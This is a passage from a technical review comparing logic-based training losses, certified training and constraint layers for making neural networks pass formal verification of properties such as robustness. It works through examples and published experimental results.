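The left-hand side is a definition, so the theorem's content is the equality. Capucci and colleagues show that the proof system behaves as logicians expect. For instance, it can't prove a contradiction with positive strength, and any proof that uses an intermediate lemma can be replaced by a direct proof that is at least as strong. A lower loss therefore means a stronger proof, so gradient descent on the loss has a logical justification that DL2's theorem doesn't provide.

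A formula can be satisfied in this graded sense and still be false in the ordinary, crisp sense. The "or" of two violations of 0.1 with p = 2 is again an example. Each part has strength e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905, and the rule for "or" gives √(0.905² + 0.905²) ≈ 1.28. The theorem holds for this formula, and the formula counts as satisfied even though both of its parts are violated.

Capucci and colleagues also derive what they call a traditional, binary result, in which a formula counts as satisfied when its provability is above 0. But provability is e^(−loss), which is positive for every finite loss, so a network that misses a requirement by 100 would still pass, with a provability of about 10⁻⁴⁴.

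The theory has one atom for each class and uses the network's raw score as the atom's loss. Since a lower loss means a truer atom, the atom for "7" becomes less true as the network becomes more confident that the image shows a 7. A score of 2 gives strength 0.14, and −2 gives 7.4. A formula that uses "7" by itself would therefore train the network in the wrong direction unless we add a minus sign. The reversal doesn't affect comparisons between two scores, because the user chooses the direction. It also doesn't affect the requirement Flinkow and colleagues used in an experiment, that exactly one of two opposite faces of a die is visible, because swapping true and false for both faces leaves it unchanged.

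The theorem's largest restriction is that it covers only propositional formulas at one input. Robustness must hold for all x in the box, but this theory leaves the "for all" quantifier outside the logic. A search picks some x, and the theorem explains what the loss means there. If the search misses the worst input, the theorem still holds at the input it found but gives no information about the rest of the box.

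Capucci and colleagues call quantifiers the natural next step and expect to interpret soft ones as integrals. An integral could hide a small region of violations, just as an average over instances hides one exception. For example, suppose a soft "for all" is (1/p) · log of the average of e^(p · loss) over the box. If p = 5 and the loss is 1 on a millionth of the box and −1 everywhere else, the result is about −0.996, which counts as satisfied, although a formal verifier would reject the network because of that millionth.

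## Why do networks trained on a property still fail verification?

Training with a logical loss often brings a network much closer to satisfying a property, but a verifier rejects the network if even one input in the region violates it. Some causes of these failures are in the loss itself, and others are in the search for inputs that violate the property.

### Low losses at inputs that break the property

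A network with an average loss near zero can still violate the property, and the average doesn't determine how many images violate it. Suppose the average DL2 penalty over 1,000 images is 0.01. The network may miss the property by 0.01 on every image, by 0.1 on 100 images, or by 10 on a single image. It satisfies the property on none of the images in the first case, 90% in the second, and 99.9% in the third.

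Soft connectives can also give a violated constraint a lower loss than a satisfied one, as the earlier example with ten labels showed for "and". The Łukasiewicz "or" has the same problem. If both parts have confidence 0.45, both count as false and the "or" is violated, yet its truth value is 0.9. If the confidences are 0.8 and 0, the "or" is satisfied, but its truth value is only 0.8.

Minimizing the prediction loss can conflict with satisfying the property. The loss (θ − 3)² from the start of this report is lowest at θ = 3. Suppose a property requires θ ≤ 1, and we add λ times the DL2 penalty, max(θ − 1, 0). For θ > 1, the derivative of the sum is 2(θ − 3) + λ, which is zero at θ = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, training settles at 2.5. With λ = 3.9, it settles at 1.05, which a verifier would still reject. Further training doesn't help, because the two gradients cancel at that point. The property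 holds only if λ is at least 4.

How much the two losses conflict depends on the experiment as well as the property. In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained networks to recognise traffic signs. Their rule required each group of related signs to get a combined probability that was either very high or very low. The rule held for 22% of cases without a logical loss and 75–99% with one, but accuracy fell from 57% to between 28% and 35%. In the 2025 revision of their larger comparison, they trained much more accurate networks on the same kind of rule, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, from 98.7%.

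Sometimes the logical loss dominates training and accuracy falls. In the same comparison, networks learned rules about colour photographs such as "if 'cat' scores at least 0.1, then 'dog' scores at least as high as 'frog'". With the Łukasiewicz implication, attacks found no violation for 97% of the images, but accuracy dropped from 63% to 19%. This happened because the networks made the rules' "if" conditions false even for the correct class.

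One of two rules about handwritten digits applied when the even digits had a total probability of at least 0.6, and the other applied when the odd digits did. With four of the eight logics, the rule for even digits applied to every test image and the rule for odd digits to none. The networks therefore gave most of the probability to even digits, including for images of odd ones. (The paper's summary of this result swaps even and odd.) Accuracy stayed near 91%, since 7 can still be the most probable single digit when the even digits have a higher total probability.

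### Violations that the search misses

Training covers sampled inputs, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions random samples say very little about the worst case. Suppose the correct class leads its closest rival by 1. Suppose also that the lead depends linearly on 784 pixels, so that changing any pixel by some amount changes the lead by 0.05 times that amount, upwards for some pixels and downwards for others. If every pixel may move by 0.1, moving each one in the harmful direction lowers the lead by

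784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92

so the wrong class wins easily. Random changes mostly cancel out. If each pixel moves by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the effect on the lead has a standard deviation of

0.05 × √784 × 0.1/√3 ≈ 0.08

A random sample would have to land about 12 standard deviations from the average to reveal the violation, so sampling is extremely unlikely to find it.

A gradient-based search finds this violation in one step if it minimises the lead, because the derivative for each pixel has size 0.05 and its sign gives the direction to move. But the search misses the violation if it maximises the DL2 penalty, max(−lead, 0). That penalty is constant wherever the property holds, so its gradient is zero there and the search never leaves the original image.

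A search can also climb the wrong hill. Take a single input x between −1 and 1, and a loss

ℓ(x) = max(x, −2x) − 1.5

where a positive value means a violation. From x = 0.1, PGD moves right, because ℓ rises in that direction, and stops at the edge of the region with ℓ(1) = −0.5. The true maximum is ℓ(−1) = 0.5, so PGD's lower bound on the worst case is too low by 1. Training that minimises the loss at x = 1 may leave the violation at x = −1 untouched. Starting the search again from a negative x would find it here, but an image has far more hills than this example, and no number of restarts proves that the search has climbed the highest.

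### Three measures of success

Casadio and colleagues separated three questions that earlier papers had often run together. Does the property hold? If not, how easily can an attacker find a violation? And how often will an ordinary user run into one? Each has its own measure:

- *Constraint accuracy* is the share of random points in the regions around the test images that satisfy the property.
- *Constraint security* is the share of test images for which an attack, usually PGD, finds no violation.
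- *Constraint satisfaction* is the share of test images for which the property holds throughout the region.

Only a verifier can prove the last of these, and only if it finishes in time. *Verified constraint satisfaction* is the share of images for which the verifier returns a proof.

An image with a proof can't have a violation for the attack to find. On the same images, therefore,

verified satisfaction ≤ true satisfaction ≤ security

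An attack may find no violation on an image for which the verifier can't prove the property, either because the attack missed a violation or because the verifier ran out of time on an image where the property holds. If the verifier finds counterexamples for 60% of images and the attack for only 10%, the attack missed violations for at least 50% of images.

Casadio and colleagues point out that constraint accuracy has no fixed relation to security. In the experiment with cats, dogs and frogs, random points satisfied the rules for 65% of images under Gödel training, while the attack found no violation for 86%. The attack therefore found violations for fewer images than random noise did, although one would expect it to find more.

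### The first measurements

Casadio and colleagues applied these measures to clothing photographs and traffic signs. Each network had one hidden layer, which they cut from 100 neurons to 30 so that Marabou could verify it. They trained with DL2 and PGD, let each pixel change by up to 0.1, and checked 200 test images per data set. Under random sampling, constraint accuracy had been 100% for standard robustness (the output changes by no more than a set limit) and more than 98% for a version that keeps the correct class's score above a threshold, but the verifier's results were very different.

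| Training property | Clothing: output changes by at most 10 | Signs: same | Clothing: class stays correct | Signs: same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Score above a threshold | 1% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Standard robustness | 65.8% | 24% | 2% | 3% |
| Lipschitz | 100% | 97% | 34% | 4.5% |

The Lipschitz property limits the change in the output to ten times the change in the input. At the edge of the box, it allows a change of 1, while the standard property allows 10. Networks trained on the Lipschitz property satisfied the weaker standard property almost everywhere, but none of the networks satisfied the Lipschitz property for even one image.

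The threshold property barely helped, possibly because of the set-up. A class that scores above 0.52 is guaranteed to rank first only if the scores are probabilities. Marabou could not handle the function that produces probabilities, so these networks had outputs between −100 and 100, where a class can score above 0.52 without ranking first.

Casadio and colleagues also trained networks on extra images that were changed slightly, some at random and some by a single gradient step. This made their small networks less secure than ordinary training did, although it helped somewhat in a larger one. Affeldt and colleagues cite the study as evidence that translating a property into a training objective naively or by hand leads to major discrepancies.

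### Perfect security and few proofs

The study left open how far security and proof can diverge on the same property. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan measured this for small networks that read handwritten digits. The property was that the correct digit's raw score stays at 3 or above when every pixel can change by up to 0.4. This is a single comparison, so the choice of "and" or "or" can't affect the result. They ran Marabou on 500 test images with a limit of 30 seconds each, and also tried smaller regions than the one used in training. The last three columns show how many images had a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

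| Training | Accuracy | Security | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logical loss | 96.5% | 79.7% | 3 / 441 / 56 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 0 / 500 / 0 |
| DL2 | 93.1% | 100% | 384 / 29 / 87 | 183 / 148 / 169 | 73 / 283 / 144 |
| Fuzzy comparison | 94.9% | 100% | 368 / 29 / 103 | 157 / 144 / 199 | 27 / 266 / 207 |

After training with either logic, the attack found no violation for any test image, but at ε = 0.4 the verifier found violations for more than half of the 500. The paper reports verified satisfaction of 20.5% for DL2 and 9.2% for the fuzzy version, excluding images on which the verifier timed out. Out of all 500 images, the figures are 14.6% and 5.4%.

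Training with the logics did help. At ε = 0.2, half the trained radius, verification succeeded for about three quarters of the images with either logic, compared with three images with ordinary training. The network behaved much better within this smaller radius than over the full one.

In the row for ordinary training, the attack found no violation for 79.7% of images, but the verifier found one for each of the 500 images it checked. A flat loss would help explain the gap. Both logics give a loss of 0 wherever the score is at least 3, and random points satisfied the property for 90.9% of images, so many of the searches probably started with no gradient to follow. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan attribute the high security to the property being easy to satisfy, since a network can simply give all ten digits high scores. That fits less well and can't be the whole explanation, because the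 verifier refuted the same property every time.

The paper itself blames unsuitable attack settings, along with the lack of any guarantee from PGD. (One passage says that PGD minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It should say a lower bound, as a later passage does.)

### Comparing the logics with a verifier

The 2026 experiments by Flinkow and colleagues are the broadest test so far of whether the choice of logic changes the verifier's answer. They compare DL2, four fuzzy logics, the smooth connectives from Signal Temporal Logic (STL) and Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), though not every logic on every property. The main results cover four properties:

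- *Strong classification robustness:* the correct class's raw score stays above a fixed threshold.
- *Classification robustness:* the correct class keeps the highest score.
- *Clothing and footwear:* a garment scores higher as its own class than as any kind of footwear, and the reverse for footwear.
- *Exactly one:* for each pair of opposite faces of a die, the network reports exactly one as visible.

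The robustness properties use handwritten digits and clothing photographs. The researchers also photographed real dice and labelled the three visible faces by hand, which gave 272 training and 68 test images. The networks are tiny, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels followed by two fully connected layers. The researchers trained each one for 100 rounds and scaled the logical loss so that its gradient was half as large as that of the prediction loss. They didn't tune this weight separately for each logic.

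The researchers then ran Marabou through Vehicle on a fixed random sample of images, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. They repeated everything with five random seeds. Even at this size, verification took almost nine days of computing time, more than twice as long as training.

They also ran two attacks on each network, one using the loss from the network's own training and the other using the loss from QLL. Without the second attack, a logic that makes violations hard to find would look like one that prevents them. The table gives average percentages for classification robustness on handwritten digits at ε = 0.2.

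| Training | Accuracy | Random points satisfy it | Own attack finds nothing | QLL attack finds nothing | Proved | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logical loss | 97.6 | 94.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Yager | 97.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
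| STL | 97.7 | 85.0 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

The fuzzy networks have the best results in the table when tested with their own attacks, which found no violation for 92–95% of images. But the verifier did not prove the property for any image. Almost no checks timed out, so it found counterexamples for more than 99% of the images. The QLL attack found nearly all of these violations with the same number of steps and restarts, so the fuzzy attacks missed violations that were not hard to find.

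The fuzzy attacks found hardly more violations than random noise did (see the column for random points), as we would expect if their gradients were zero at most starting points. A fuzzy comparison has zero gradient once it holds, and at most random points the correct digit already has the top score. Training uses the same attack to find bad inputs. If it rarely finds any, the logical loss has little to correct, and the network ends up much like one trained without the property. This would explain why the fuzzy networks closely match the ordinary ones in accuracy, on random points and under the QLL attack.

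The gap is different for QLL, where the attack found violations for about 32% of images, while the verifier refuted 24% and couldn't decide 30%. So there is no sign that the attack missed any violations, and the true share of robust images is probably between 46% and 68%. A longer time limit for the verifier might close much of this gap.

The results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation is 23.2 points for QLL's average of 46.0% and 21.6 points for DL2's 10.4%. With five runs and no negative values, DL2's spread means that almost all of its success came from one run. For example, one run at 49% and four at about 1% would produce the published figures. On clothing photographs, the same property was verified for 23.2% (±9.6) of images with QLL and for none with DL2 or STL.

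### Two figures for clothing and footwear

The paper gives two verified shares for QLL on the clothing and footwear property, 97.4% in its summary of results and 87.2% in its main table. The full results in the appendix show that both figures are for the full radius, ε = 0.1, but with different values of p, the hardness of the soft connectives.

| Training | Accuracy | Own attack finds nothing | QLL attack finds nothing | Proved | Unknown |
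|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logical loss | 87.4% | – | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| QLL, p = 1 | 84.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 97.4% | 2.0% |
| QLL, p = 2 | 84.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 90.4% | 8.2% |
| QLL, p = 5 | 85.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| QLL, p = 10 | 85.3% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 88.0% | 10.4% |

The summary therefore quotes the best of four settings, but even the worst is far ahead of DL2. Nearly all the variation between settings comes from timeouts. The verifier, Marabou, found counterexamples for only 0.6% to 1.6% of images at any value of p. Networks trained with p = 1 were easier to verify or refute, but there is little evidence that they violated the property less often.

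DL2's attack found violations of this property for 0.2% of images, while the verifier refuted the property for about 32%. The attack therefore missed most of the violations, and the fuzzy logics have the same problem here.

### A tie, and some weak results

For strong classification robustness, the property was verified on 93.4% of the handwritten digits for networks trained with either QLL or STL, with the same accuracy and spread, and on 24.2% for those trained with DL2. QLL and STL match because the property is a single comparison, "the correct score y is at least δ", with no "and" or "or" for them to translate differently. Both use the loss δ − y, while DL2 uses max(δ − y, 0).

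This comparison is the cleanest evidence in the paper on flat gradients, because the losses differ only in the clipping at 0. Clipping has two effects that the experiment can't separate. At a point where the property holds, the clipped loss is flat, so it gives the search no direction to follow and doesn't train the network to build a safety margin.

The 93.4% is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because adding the same number to all ten raw scores changes no prediction but can lift the correct score above any threshold. An unclipped loss keeps rewarding a network for larger shifts of this kind. The networks trained with QLL may well have learned something better than this shift, but the property doesn't require it.

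The dice results are weak for every logic. After QLL training, the verifier proved "exactly one" for 14.7% of images (±10.3), or about ten of the 68 test images. The figure was 10.6% for STL, 6.2% for ordinary training, and between 2.9% and 5.9% for DL2 and the fuzzy logics. The spreads are so wide that this order could easily change in another five runs. The QLL attack was also less reliable here. Under QLL training, it found no violation for about half of the images, but the verifier refuted the property for 79%, so the attack missed violations for at least 29%. Each die rule contains an "or", and an attack has to make both alternatives fail at the same input.

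The appendix also tests a fifth property, which only requires the network not to report two opposite faces together. STL and QLL did about equally well, with 72–82% and 70–83% verified, depending on the settings. Gödel and Łukasiewicz training gave the same printed figures as ordinary training for accuracy, proofs and timeouts, including the spreads, so the logical loss apparently never changed those networks.

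The paper's claim that QLL consistently does better than any other logic is too strong. QLL clearly leads on classification robustness and on clothing and footwear, but it ties with STL on strong robustness and roughly ties on the fifth property.

### What explains QLL's lead?

Flinkow and colleagues consider several explanations: a range of values that extends below zero, connectives that approach the minimum and maximum, and shadow-lifting. They concede that their experiments can't fully separate these, but say the results confirm the importance of shadow-lifting because the fuzzy logics did worst. Shadow-lifting may help, but it isn't enough. The product "and" is shadow-lifting, yet training with product logic gave 0% verified digits for classification robustness, the same as training with the fuzzy logics that lack the property. Training with STL also gave 0%.

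The design of the attack may also contribute to these failures. For every logic, the attack searched for bad inputs by maximising that logic's own loss, which the original DL2 search did not do. This puts DL2 and the fuzzy logics at a disadvantage wherever their loss is flat. The attacks on digits and clothing also had only two restarts. A better search might have improved the results for DL2 and the fuzzy logics considerably, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

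The researchers call their experiments purely demonstrative because the networks and data sets are small and the properties simple, and they say they can't adequately explain why QLL works as well as it does. Two of the four, Capucci and Komendantskaya, also developed the logic that performed best. They declare no competing interests. The verifier's proofs don't depend on anyone's preferences, but the choice of properties, attack settings and logics for comparison does. Affeldt and colleagues, including Komendantskaya, had earlier written that empirical comparisons such as the one by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan can't give a clear, principled answer about which logic suits training. The code and data for the 2026 experiments are public, so another group could repeat them with the original DL2 search.

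## What narrows the gap between training and verification?

PGD and a verifier such as α,β-CROWN approach the worst case from opposite sides. PGD evaluates the loss at the worst input it can find, while the verifier computes a bound that holds at every input in the region:

loss at PGD's input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ bound over the region

Training on PGD's inputs lowers the loss at those inputs, but verification requires a low upper bound on the loss over all allowed inputs. *Certified training* computes this bound during training and minimises it. In 2024, Flinkow and colleagues named certified training as the immediate focus of their work.

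### Training on an upper bound

The simplest way to get such a bound is *interval bound propagation* (IBP). It starts from the interval in which each input may vary and works through the network layer by layer, computing an interval that must contain each neuron's value. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(x + 1, 0), h₂ = max(x, 0), m = h₁ − w · h₂ + 0.5

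Let m be the lead of the correct class over the only other class, and let w be a trainable weight that starts at 1. The property is m ≥ 0 for every x in the range. The network already satisfies it, since the smallest value of m is 0.5, at x = −1.

Intervals can't show this. With h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, the lower bound on m is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. That bound combines the lowest h₁, at x = −1, with the highest h₂, at x = 1.

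The DL2 penalty max(−m, 0) is 0 at every input, so a search for violations would find nothing to correct. But the upper bound on the penalty is max(w − 0.5, 0) = 0.5, and its derivative with respect to w is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, five gradient steps lower w to 0.5 and the bound to 0. The lower bound on m is now 0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0, which proves the property for every x.

A better bound would have proved it for the original network. *Linear* bounds preserve each neuron's dependence on x. On this range h₁ equals x + 1, and h₂ never exceeds (x + 1)/2, the straight line through its two end values. With w = 1, m is therefore at least (x + 1)/2 + 0.5, which is never below 0.5. Splitting the range at 0 also works. For x between −1 and 0, h₂ is 0, and for x between 0 and 1, h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is at most 1. In both cases m is at least 0.5.

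According to *Position* (2025), linear relaxations usually give tighter bounds, while intervals apply more generally. Surprisingly, the best certified training methods use the looser intervals.

### Results for robustness

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared several of these methods after tuning each with the same automated search. Two of them combine interval bounds with PGD. SABR propagates only a small box around an input that PGD finds, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval bound and the loss at PGD's input. Neither training loss is guaranteed to bound the worst case, so the proofs come from running α,β-CROWN after training. The table shows some of the best results. "Proved" is the share of test images for which the correct class provably keeps the top score.

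| Data | Change per pixel | Method | Accuracy | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | IBP | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SABR | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | IBP | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% |

The best logical loss in the previous section led to proofs for 46% of digit images at the smaller radius of 0.2. The comparison favours certified training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the networks, verifiers and time limits also differed. Kaulen and colleagues used CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that is standard in this field and much larger than the networks trained on logical losses.

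Certified training greatly reduces accuracy on colour photographs. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the DL2 experiments classified 92.2% of images correctly, while networks certified at a radius of 8/255 classify little more than half correctly. Kaulen and colleagues found that progress at this radius has stalled, with plain IBP still among the best methods.

Their figures are somewhat too high because they tuned on the test images, as is common in the field. When they tuned on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. Verification is also slow. Checking the selected SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut the time to 227 hours without changing the set of best trade-offs.

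### From robustness to logical formulas

Certified training can in principle use any logical loss whose connectives are monotone. In DL2, for example, once every negation has been moved inward to the comparisons, raising the penalty for any comparison never lowers the penalty for the whole formula. So if we replace each comparison's penalty with its upper bound over the region, DL2's sums and products give an upper bound for the formula's penalty. A bound of 0 proves the property throughout the region, because a DL2 penalty of 0 means the formula holds.

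The logic still has to be sound, so Łukasiewicz logic would fail here, however tight the bounds are.

"Or" makes the bounds looser. For example, "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 0" is always true, so the product of the two comparisons' penalties is 0 everywhere. But for x between −1 and 1, each penalty reaches 1 somewhere in the range, so the upper bound on their product is 1. Splitting the range at 0 lowers the bound to 0, because in each half, one of the comparisons always holds.

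Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, apply this kind of splitting to a property that is not about robustness. They train a controller, for example for a hovering drone, together with a function V that acts like a measure of energy. For every state x in a large box B, with x′ as the next state, they require

if V(x) < ρ, then V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x) and x′ is in B

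where ρ and κ are positive constants. V is zero only at the target state, so a drone that starts with V below ρ must settle there. Their loss for one state is the smaller of two numbers. One is ρ − V(x), which is at most 0 when the antecedent is false. The other is the sum of the penalties for the two parts of the consequent. "Or" is therefore a minimum, as in Gödel logic, and "and" is a sum, as in DL2.

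A bound over the whole of B would be far too loose, so training starts with tens of thousands of smaller boxes. After each pass, it splits the boxes whose bound still allows a violation. For the hardest drone task, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to about 20 million in two hours. At the end, the bound proved the property on 94% of them. α,β-CROWN then started from these boxes and proved the property on the rest.

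| Drone task | Training | Verification time | Size of the safe region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller sees the full state | Counterexamples | 1.1 hours | 3.29 |
| Controller sees the full state | Certified | 49 seconds | 54.39 |
| Controller sees only some measurements | Counterexamples | 8.9 hours | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Controller sees only some measurements | Certified | 0.8 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The safe region is the set of states from which the drone provably reaches its target. Without the boxes from training, α,β-CROWN failed to finish the last case in 12 hours.

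Shi and colleagues also add a loss term that penalises a safe region that is too small. This prevents a familiar shortcut in which V is at least ρ almost everywhere, so the antecedent is almost always false and the property holds trivially.

The main limit is the number of inputs. The largest system has eight, and splitting boxes along individual inputs would be infeasible for a digit image with 784 pixels. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, also write controller specifications as logical formulas, but they train on adversarial inputs and use α,β-CROWN only to certify the result.

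### Retraining on counterexamples

A verifier's counterexamples are violations that the search during training missed, so the network can be trained on them and verified again. Each round repairs the network at a finite number of points, and new violations can appear elsewhere. If the counterexamples come from regions around test images, training on them also means that those images no longer provide an independent test.

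The "counterexamples" rows in the table above come from a method of this kind, although it found counterexamples with PGD because PGD is faster than a solver. Shi and colleagues argue that such training removes noticeable violations but leaves the verifier's bounds loose, which explains the long verification times.

*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2024) avoids most of the computation needed for verification by changing the network so that a solver can check it easily. A network of any size computes a list of internal features z. Two much simpler functions of the input give a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and the network clips z to those limits. A final linear layer turns the clipped features into the output. The solver checks every z within the limits, without analyzing the large network. If no such z violates the property, the full network can't either.

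For example, let the output be 2z + 1, with z clipped to between 0 and 2, and require an output of at most 4. The solver returns z = 2, where the output is 5. Repairing this point with the smallest change to the weight and offset (2 and 1) gives 1.6z + 0.8, which is exactly 4 at z = 2. A second search finds no violations, so the property holds for every input, whatever the large network computes.

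In training, one such correction follows every gradient step, and a longer series comes at the end. The corrections may not converge, but every network in the study ended with a full guarantee. Accuracy was usually close to that of the alternatives. The clipped networks took about twice as long to run as ordinary ones, while correcting each prediction afterwards could take up to 8,192 times as long. Cleaning only the training labels left violations on more than half of the test examples in the worst cases.

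The method accepts rules that forbid pairs of labels and rules of the form "if the input is in Q, the output is in R", where linear inequalities define Q and R. Francobaldi and Lombardi deliberately leave out local robustness, since a guarantee around a fixed set of examples gives little assurance about new inputs. They also leave rounding errors to future work.

### Asking for more than the property requires

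Training rarely reaches a loss of exactly 0, so it makes sense to train on a stricter constraint than the specification. If the specification is s ≤ t, we can train on s ≤ t − δ for some margin δ > 0, with the DL2 penalty max(s − t + δ, 0). The network then satisfies the original property at any input where the penalty is at most δ. In the earlier example, two scores stopped 0.01 apart in the wrong order. With a margin of 0.02, a remaining penalty of 0.01 would have left them in the right order.

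A margin can also extend test results to nearby untested inputs. Suppose the correct class leads by at least 0.5 at every tested point, and this lead changes by at most 10 per unit of input. The lead then stays non-negative within 0.05 of each point. A grid of tests could therefore cover the region and prove the property when there are only one or two input dimensions, but with 784 pixels, even two values per pixel would require 2⁷⁸⁴ tests.

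The margin has to compare scores with each other, since a network can meet a fixed threshold by raising all of them equally. Even so, a larger difference between scores doesn't necessarily mean the network is more robust. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 makes every difference 10 times larger without changing how easy the network is to fool.

A larger training radius avoids this problem. In the previous section, DL2 training at a radius of 0.4 led to far more proofs at 0.2 than at 0.4, though no network was trained at 0.2 for comparison. Kaulen and colleagues let their search choose the training radius and found it influential on several tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP improved mainly because of a scaled radius and a smaller weight on the interval bound. The proved share rose from 27.7% in an earlier benchmark to 30.7%, and accuracy rose from 36.0% to 39.8%. The study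 doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

The radius ε can't grow indefinitely. If two images of different classes differ by less than 2ε in every pixel, the boxes around them overlap, and no network can give the shared images both labels. A margin also doesn't prove anything by itself in high dimensions, so a verifier still has to check the network.

### Building the property into the output layer

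A constraint layer makes forbidden outputs impossible. Flinkow and colleagues list four recent designs, which differ mainly in the constraints they accept.

| Layer | Constraints | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CCN+ | propositional rules about labels | adjusts the scores until they obey the rules |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | propositional rules about labels | gives forbidden combinations probability 0 and rescales the rest |
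| Disjunctive Refinement Layer | "and", "or" and "not" over linear inequalities | moves a forbidden output to an allowed one |
| Probabilistic Algebraic Layer | the same, for continuous outputs | gives forbidden regions probability 0 and rescales the rest |

For the rule "every cat is an animal", a layer can output the larger of the "cat" and "animal" scores as its "animal" score. Then, if both labels use the same threshold, anything labeled a cat is also labeled an animal.

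Numbers are harder, because the allowed values can form separate ranges. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) introduced a layer for linear inequalities, which can't express "if … then". *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extended it with the Disjunctive Refinement Layer. In one of the paper's examples, x₅ must lie between x₁ and x₄, and if it exceeds x₂, it must be at least x₃. If x₁ to x₄ are 1, 3, 6 and 8, the allowed values are 1 to 3 and 6 to 8. The layer moves a forbidden value to the nearest allowed one, so 4 becomes 3 and 5 becomes 6.

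With several outputs, the layer fixes them one at a time, and the early values must allow valid values for the later ones. Here x₁ must not exceed x₄, or no x₅ could satisfy the rule. The layer derives such implied conditions before training, and their number can grow very rapidly.

Stoian and Giunchiglia tested the layer on five kinds of model that generate synthetic tabular data. Without it, more than half of the generated rows broke the rules in 13 of 25 cases, including five in which every row did. Adding the layer eliminated all violations and made the data more useful for training other models.

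*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Probabilistic Algebraic Layer, which returns a distribution instead of one value. If x₅ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8, its density is 1/8. The allowed pieces have a total length of 4, so the layer sets the density to 1/4 there and 0 elsewhere. For realistic shapes, such as the walkable area on a map, this rescaling needs an integral. Kurscheidt and colleagues use polynomial densities, whose integrals they can compute exactly, and do the computationally heavy part once before training. The amount of computation grows with the number of outputs, the degree of the polynomials and the number of simple pieces that make up the allowed region.

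### Why allowed outputs can still be fragile

A constraint layer checks each output separately, but robustness depends on how outputs for different inputs compare. If a tiny change to a photograph turns "red light" into "green light", both outputs satisfy the rule that a light can't be red and green at once. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer can even magnify a change, as in the example above, where 4.49 becomes 3 and 4.51 becomes 6. A layer also can't enforce "the correct class keeps the highest score", because the correct class of a new image is unknown.

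When a rule mentions neither the label nor a second input, a Semantic Probabilistic Layer's guarantee automatically covers every perturbed image. The "exactly one" property for dice is such a rule. Even the best logical loss led to few proofs of this property, but the layer could guarantee it for every image. The reported faces could still be wrong.

### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Guarantee | Properties | Network size | Accuracy |
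|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | the whole region, where the final bound succeeds | mostly robustness, plus stability of controllers | seven-layer image networks; controllers with up to eight inputs | large losses on colour photographs |
| Retraining on counterexamples | none until a complete check finds no more | whatever the solver accepts | limited by the solver, except with clipped features | close to the alternatives with clipped features |
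| Margins | none without a verifier | any with a numerical limit | any, but the verifier sets a limit | depends on the margin |
| Constraint layers | every output | rules about a single output | any, but complex constraints are costly | from clear gains to large losses |

The large loss in the last row is the Semantic Probabilistic Layer's earlier result on CIFAR-100.

The form of the property should therefore decide the method. If the property restricts each output separately, a constraint layer is the safest choice, and training only has to make the predictions accurate. If it compares outputs or depends on the correct label, certified training has the strongest results, and a larger training radius can improve them. A logical loss works with any architecture, as Flinkow and colleagues point out, so a network can also combine a constraint layer for rules about its outputs with a logical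 loss for robustness. The hardest case is a formula that contains several alternatives, depends on the correct label, and must hold across a region of images. A constraint layer can't express it, "or" loosens the bounds, and the splitting that would tighten them has so far worked only with a handful of inputs.
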